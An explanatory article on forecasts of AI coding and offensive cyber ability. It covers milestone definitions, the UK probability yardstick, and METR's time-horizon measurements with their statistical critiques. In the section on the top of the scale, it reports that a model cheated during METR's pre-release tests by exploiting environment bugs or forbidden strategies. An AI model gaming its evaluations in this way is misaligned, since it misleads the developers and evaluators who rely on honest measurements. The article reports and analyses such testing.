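# Forecasts of AI coding and offensive cyber ability, and how they are tested

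## What is forecast, and what makes a forecast checkable

Forecasts of AI coding and offensive cyber ability are estimates of when AI will write software better than the best human engineers, and when it will break into computer systems without human help. Researchers, AI companies and governments publish them. The two abilities overlap because both require skill with code, and a system that can build a large program can often find flaws in one. Much of AI research is writing and running code, so a system that took over this work would probably speed up the development of later AI systems.

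Two forecasts from 2026 express their estimates in different ways. The first comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put his median date for an "Automated Coder" at mid-2028. The second comes from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reported in *NCSC annual review* (2026). Ransomware locks up a victim's data or machines until the victim pays.

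To check later whether these forecasts were right, a reader needs to know four things: the ability (or the event that would reveal it), the conditions under which the forecast holds, the probability and the date. Kokotajlo names an ability and gives a median date, which means even odds that the ability arrives by then. The NCSC names an event, a date that is vaguer than it looks, and a probability in words that an official scale converts to numbers. In this short form, neither forecast states any conditions.

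### The coding milestones

Forecasters of automated coding use several milestones, which are easy to confuse. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets numerical thresholds for one of them, the Superhuman Coder. With 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. (An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, using tools such as a terminal, until it finishes a task or its budget runs out.) On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer takes. The agents would therefore do the coding of 900 engineers as fast as its best one for every research engineer the company employs. They must also cover every researcher's specialism. The definition includes carrying out experiments, but not thinking them up or ranking them.

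The Automated Coder has no such numbers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can do all of a project's coding and replace the entire coding staff. By April 2026, the group was describing the same milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The two definitions are not quite equivalent. A company might choose to keep the AI even though its engineers still did something useful alongside it, and it would then meet the 2026 definition but arguably not the 2025 one.

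A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), AI reaches this milestone, roughly, when the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. This is a higher bar than the Automated Coder's, which only has to be worth more than the company's own engineers.

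Suppose a system can code any experiment its company's researchers describe, and does it so well that the company would rather lose its engineers than the system. It is faster than the best engineers, but nowhere near 30 times as fast, and it uses far more than 5% of the company's computing power. Its own ideas for experiments are poor. This system is an Automated Coder. It is too slow and uses too much computing power to be a Superhuman Coder, and it is not a Superhuman AI Researcher because people still have to choose the experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends partly on how good the AI's research taste is when it takes over the coding and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work.

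### How tests stand in for the milestones

Forecasters watch test scores because no company will actually have to choose between its engineers and its AI, and if one did, outsiders might not hear of it right away. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast what the leading company develops internally, and allowed for a median lag of 1.2 months, and perhaps as many as six, between internal and public models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on RE-Bench, whose tasks resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models. Its scores mean little without a human baseline, which is usually the time a skilled person needs for a task but on RE-Bench is the score people reach in a given time. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI, Anthropic's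 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored roughly 0.6.

That 0.6 depends on the set-up as much as on the model. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and in this case it let the model try several times and keep its best attempt. Testers also have to limit effort, often with a token budget, which caps how much text (counted in tokens, or word fragments) a model may read and write in one attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic's extrapolation used a time limit of 16 hours per task. The same model can score differently with another scaffold or a larger budget, so a forecast about a benchmark has to specify both.

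Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Lifland and Jurkovic set the saturation point for RE-Bench at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts, and their fitted curve reached it in 2026. They thought a system that had saturated RE-Bench would still need to handle codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and vague requests that come without ready-made tests for checking the code, to count as a Superhuman Coder.

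The most influential measure in these forecasts is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Even with an exact definition of a capability, forecasters can disagree about which measurement would show that AI has met it. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the definition of a Superhuman Coder together, but Lifland's median estimate of the horizon it would need was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. They now prefer to track uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. An uplift of 2 means they work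 twice as fast.

### Offensive cyber ability

There is no agreed definition of a superhuman hacker. Comparison with the best engineer, which can define a superhuman coder, works poorly for hacking, probably because an attack's success depends on the particular defender. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar point about defence in June 2026. He told organisations to measure themselves against their opponents and not against others in their industry, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). Researchers and governments instead describe offensive ability by the tasks an AI can do, the networks it can breach or the danger thresholds it has crossed.

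The tasks are often capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that an agent solves by finding a hidden string. To test attacks on networks, testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent can safely attempt an attack of many steps. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer, at which a model requires stronger safeguards or limits on release. OpenAI calls its highest level "Critical". Developers look for such abilities with red-team evaluations, in which experts try to find out what harm a model could do or help with. Because it also matters who can get an ability, forecasters look at the open-weight lag, the time by which freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones on the same tests.

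A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw is a known vulnerability, and an attacker has to find systems that lack the update. Finding zero-days and quickly exploiting known flaws are different abilities, so a forecast of one doesn't cover the other. The NCSC expected AI to scale up existing techniques more than to find new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

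Of the British assessments, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) comes closest to giving a milestone, which is "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" with no skilled person involved. This is more definite than "AI-powered malware", which could cover anything from a program a criminal wrote with an AI assistant to one that makes its own decisions inside a network. But two analysts could still disagree about whether a given attack was "advanced".

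### Percentiles and conditions

Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and publish a few points of the distribution. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085, which leaves 10% for later or never. Those dates are his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th percentile is the median, and the range from the 10th to the 90th is an 80% interval.

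Lifland's median is five years after his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. The interval is this lopsided because progress can beat expectations by only the few years between now and the expected date, but it can stall for decades. This skew also means the most likely single year may come before the median. Lifland and Jurkovic's modelled forecasts all had 2027 among the most likely years for a Superhuman Coder, though some of their medians were later.

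One person can also have two distributions. Lifland's model produced a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. Whoever checks the forecast should use the later date, because that was the one he believed at the time. (By April 2026 he had moved to mid-2030.)

Then there are the conditions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else does, or does not, happen. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Write A for arrival by the date and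 S for a slowdown. The overall probability is then

P(A) = P(A | no S) × P(no S) + P(A | S) × P(S)

and the forecasters' "likely" describes only P(A | no S). If a slowdown is possible and would delay the milestone, the overall probability is lower. And if a slowdown does come, the forecast lapses, so a missed date counts neither for it nor against it. That is reasonable, but it leaves room for a quarrel over how long a pause has to be before it is "substantial".

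Government assessments are also conditional. In 2025 the NCSC said there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lagged or did not change.

### The British probability scale

British intelligence analysts prefer to express probability in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. To use these words consistently, they follow a fixed scale, the Probability Yardstick, which gives terms such as "realistic possibility" a numerical meaning. The scale appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

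| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Some of these ranges may surprise readers used to the everyday meanings of the words. The NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, which means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, high enough that a power grid operator should not ignore it. "Highly likely" leaves a 10% to 20% chance that the event does not happen. If the analysts judge well, one or two in every ten such forecasts should fail, so a single failure is little evidence of poor judgment.

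Analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. The rating reflects the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can judge an event "highly likely" with low confidence, meaning that the evidence strongly favours it but new information could easily change their judgement.

This precision is lost if a report changes the word for the probability. In June 2026 the NCSC assessed whether attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in the ageing technology of critical infrastructure. The Record reported the judgement as "highly likely". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank that hosted Horne's speech, has "likely", which lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The higher range is probably right, since the government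 used "highly likely" in a parliamentary answer in July, according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In November AsiaOne wrote that the UK "will likely face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, but its headline said "will face". The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, also omits the probability and has the UK "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years.

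The date of the ransomware forecast is no more precise. Constantin gives it as "by 2028" and EconoTimes as "before 2028", which would end the forecast on 31 December 2027. "Within two years", counted from November 2026, would end it in late 2028. If the first such attack came in spring 2028, the NCSC's forecast would have missed the earlier deadline but met the later one.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

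Many of the dates in this field come from a quantity, such as the time horizon, that keeps doubling. The doubling time is the number of months this takes. A year holds 12 ÷ (doubling time) doublings, so

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
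| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100 times |

Changing a doubling time by a month or so can make a large difference to yearly growth. In April 2026 Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises yearly growth from about 4.5 times to 8 times. To convert yearly growth back to a doubling time in months, divide 12 by log₂(yearly factor). The AI Futures Project's 2025 figure for the revenue of frontier AI companies, growth of about 4.1 times a year, is equivalent to doubling every 5.9 months.

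The formula holds only while the doubling time stays constant. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a faster pattern in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that pattern, the table understates the growth.

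## Measuring coding ability by the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Researchers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart of it, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR chose to measure the length of tasks because AI agents often had the knowledge needed for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains.

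### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The one it introduced in January 2026 has 228, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to judge it. The parts of a task also have to depend on each other. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long debugging job counts as a single long task, because each fix may expose a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

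METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a slow outlier less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), there are usually about four attempts per task. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

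Next come the models. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on every task in the main suite, within a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The result is a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time, and METR fits a logistic curve to it:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

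Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, e^(−β).

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the exponent has to satisfy

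β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

and therefore

t = h ÷ 2^(ln 4/β)

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor of 2^(ln 4/β). The flatter the curve, the bigger the gap.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in METR's evaluation, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio is about 5.5, which gives a β of about 0.57 and a predicted success rate of 86% on a 15-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. A model can therefore fail a fair share of tasks well below its horizon and still complete some far above it.

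The same arithmetic puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, no model could reach 99% success at any length.

To find the trend, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, appears as a straight line. It also tried linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than either. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the trend to be a straight line.

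### How people misread a horizon

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, measured by how long the task takes a person. Many readers take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours, but an agent can run for a day and still fail. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

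At the task length of its 50% horizon, a model may succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated runs were independent and the fitted curve were right, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Something besides length makes a task easy or hard for a particular model, and the horizon averages over these differences.

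METR times contractors who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. This is one likely reason why *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were more than 30 times the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work.

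### From seven months to four

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the task suite, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed its testing software, which mattered less than the changes to the tasks. The new suite did not change the estimate of the long-run doubling time, but it gave a higher estimate of recent growth.

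| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row of version 1.1 uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The starting year affects the doubling time far more than the task suite does. The original paper's headline figure was a doubling every seven months. News reports often say that its chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to version 1.1's rate since 2023.

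GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the task suite, while those of two early GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models themselves had not changed. The trend line got steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them, and it accepted the change in exchange for a better suite.

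### The top of the scale

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

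The first four rows are METR's figures from January 2026. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, so its later figures for the same models can differ. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 hours literally because the suite had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of those.

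To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. They had few for Opus 4.6. By Cotra's count, it at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. No data constrain the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the point where it crosses 50% by many hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the test set had only five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

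Cheating made things worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. A reviewer who counts such runs as successes gets a longer horizon than one who counts them as failures, and for this model the estimate depended heavily on that choice. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of the test.)

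### The November 2026 update

METR had known for some time that it needed harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the replacement, a set of new measurements of public models, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the second half of the title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

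The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on this suite, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At the 2025 paper's pace of one doubling every seven months, going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week would have taken about 5.6 doublings, or more than three years, lasting into 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131 days that METR had already measured in January for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024, so it does not show that growth has sped up again. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026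 or 2027 from about tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, which is evidence against an early slowdown.

METR also gave models tasks that need judgement, and they did badly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. That is a demanding standard, since these researchers design evaluations for a living. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

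A likely explanation is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims that AI will have rapid effects, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the result.

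These failures matter more for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs research taste, than for the Automated Coder, but they have some bearing on coding too. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, which draws on its author's experience at METR, suggests, among other things, that longer tasks are usually less well defined and need more judgement. METR removes much of this vagueness from its suite so that a program can score the tasks. A week-long task in the suite may therefore be easier for an AI than a typical week of a programmer's work.

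### Are all doublings equal?

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, showed in October 2026 that the first step is much easier than the second.

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. In the simpler of their two statistical models, they replaced log₂ t in the curve with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth function that never decreases, and estimated its shape from the data. The other model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, and accounts for the tendency of related tasks, and repeated runs of the same task, to succeed or fail together.

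In both, f was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means that tasks that take people 5 minutes and tasks that take them 25 are, on average, about equally hard for AI. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise its horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30.

A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was fitted to better, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs on tasks they had held back. They split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both new statistical models did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a modified version of METR's method. That version had done better than METR's original method on 11 of the 12. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's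 95% intervals.

The flaw is real, but it affects a part of the chart that the best models have already passed. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in the flat stretch, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, was already beyond it. Some of the growth in horizon between them probably took little improvement in ability, so any trend line that starts in 2023 should be treated with caution. Growth since early 2025 is in the region where the straight line fits well. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

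Their second model gives each AI an overall ability score without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these scores and laid them over METR's chart, the scores matched it almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore be a sound record of general ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

The same problem could affect the newest models. The tasks in this analysis stop at about 30 hours, short of the work-week horizon that METR reported a month later, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line. If f has another flat stretch above 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply without much gain in ability, and if it has a steep one, steady progress would look like a stall.

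Gregory Lewis (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that benchmark scores may rank models without measuring how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score can reflect a large one in ability, or the reverse. If so, no chart of scores can establish whether progress is speeding up. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans partly addresses this, since an hour is the same unit whichever model is tested. But it measures the tasks, and doubling the length of the tasks a model can do doesn't necessarily double anything that an employer or an attacker cares about.

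### Weak baselines and the choice of tasks

In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some experts fail.

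But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, which shifts the whole line up without changing its slope. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data cannot rule out. The expert estimates could also change the slope because they are concentrated among the longest tasks. If experts overestimate how long those tasks take, the newest models' estimated horizons are too long and the estimated doubling time is too short.

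The choice of tasks is harder to correct for, because there is no agreed population of software tasks to sample from. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the first suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon just by training on such contests. A larger suite is harder to game, but the January revision showed that even a well-meant change of suite can alter the recent doubling time by a fifth.

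Within software, the time a task takes humans is still a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts human times from the performance of AI models, found that a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in METR's data. The relationship can be much weaker outside software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work, as Nguyen and Fithian note.

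Researchers have also applied the method to hacking and to mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used it on a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A different formula, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs, ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so the choice of a logistic curve seems to matter little. The paper treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the human baseline and the type of task. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

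## Turning a trend into a date for automated coding

A doubling time gives a date only once the forecaster has chosen an end point. If the doubling time stays constant,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(level needed ÷ level now)

The current level and the doubling time come from measurements, with the errors described above. Nobody can measure the level needed for automated coding before an AI reaches it, and nobody knows whether the doubling time will stay constant. Published dates differ mostly because forecasters make different assumptions about the required level, the future doubling time, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

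### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the Superhuman Coder would arrive, using two methods. The first, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's estimates of seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. The table extends this trend from March 2025 to the horizon each of them thought a Superhuman Coder would need. It uses a working year of 2,000 hours and leaves out the rest of their model.

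| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date at a constant doubling time | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

At a constant doubling time, the two end points are 28 months apart. On the faster curve they are only eight months apart, because infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. AI would then reach any horizon, even a million years, by December 2028, so choosing this curve largely settles the date.

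Lifland and Jurkovic then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month for the lag between internal and public models. They also assumed that AI would speed up research, which had a larger effect on the date. With Lifland's median inputs, their full model gave January 2027 on the faster curve and September 2028 with a constant doubling time. The latter is about two and a half years earlier than the date in the table.

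Their second method starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed for AI to go from there to doing real work at an AI company. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates with this method. The table gives each median in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
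|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague requests without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch used the same RE-Bench forecast as Lifland and expected AI to master month-long tasks sooner than either of the others did. Its later date comes entirely from the other rows, which add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. (These sums are rough because medians don't strictly add up.) So the forecasters disagreed about how far success on well-specified tasks is from real engineering, and METR's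 trend provides little evidence about that. After allowing for factors outside the models, the medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

The code also contained a mistake. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the Superhuman Coder arrives. Halfway there, Lifland and Jurkovic meant the speed-up to be

1 + √((1.1 − 1) × (8.5 − 1)) = 1.87

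but the program calculated √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. This moved the median by about nine months. Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 after receiving feedback, and his medians rose from 2027 to 2029 for the first and from 2028 to 2030 for the second.

A writer known as titotal then published a long critique of the forecast. Much of it concerned the faster-than-exponential curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had already set the probability of that curve to about zero when running the code. The forecasters said in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of titotal's points had been useful in building the next model.

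### The AI Futures Model

That model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company's methods become twice as efficient, the same chips give it twice the effective compute. In 2020 Cotra used this quantity to estimate when someone could afford to train a system comparable to the human brain, and her median estimate for the arrival of AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. The AI Futures Model uses METR's horizons instead of the comparison with the brain.

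The forecaster first guesses what 80% horizon an Automated Coder would have. Extending METR's trend to that horizon gives the effective compute it would take to build one. The model simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that level as it adds chips and staff and improves its software. Software research speeds up as AI does more of the coding, but slows down as new ideas get harder to find and experiments compete for chips. The model reduces thousands of chip and staffing decisions to a few curves. The forecaster runs the simulation many times with different inputs to get a distribution of dates.

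Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years in December to one year by April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. The change removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which brings his forecast forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he had also adopted. He presumably reasoned that if a model with a horizon of hours could already do so much of a programmer's work, an AI wouldn't need a horizon of three years to do all of it. This is a judgement about one model, and another forecaster could have kept the requirement at three years.

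The shape of the curve mattered more. Kokotajlo assumed faster-than-exponential growth, and switching to plain exponential growth moved his forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. If he also used the four-month doubling time of recent models, the forecast became 2030.

The new model gave much later dates than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for the Superhuman Coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The new model predicted smaller speed-ups from AI before full automation, partly because the old one had ignored diminishing returns to research, and this added about two years. Slower growth in chips and staff added another year, as did the need for computing power to run experiments. Updated inputs, mostly for the time horizon, added the last year. The forecasters acknowledged that improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence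 about AI had.

### The uplift calculation

In August 2026 the forecasters turned to extrapolating coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is uplift − 1. Lifland and colleagues assume that this contribution grows exponentially, which leaves three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

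log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

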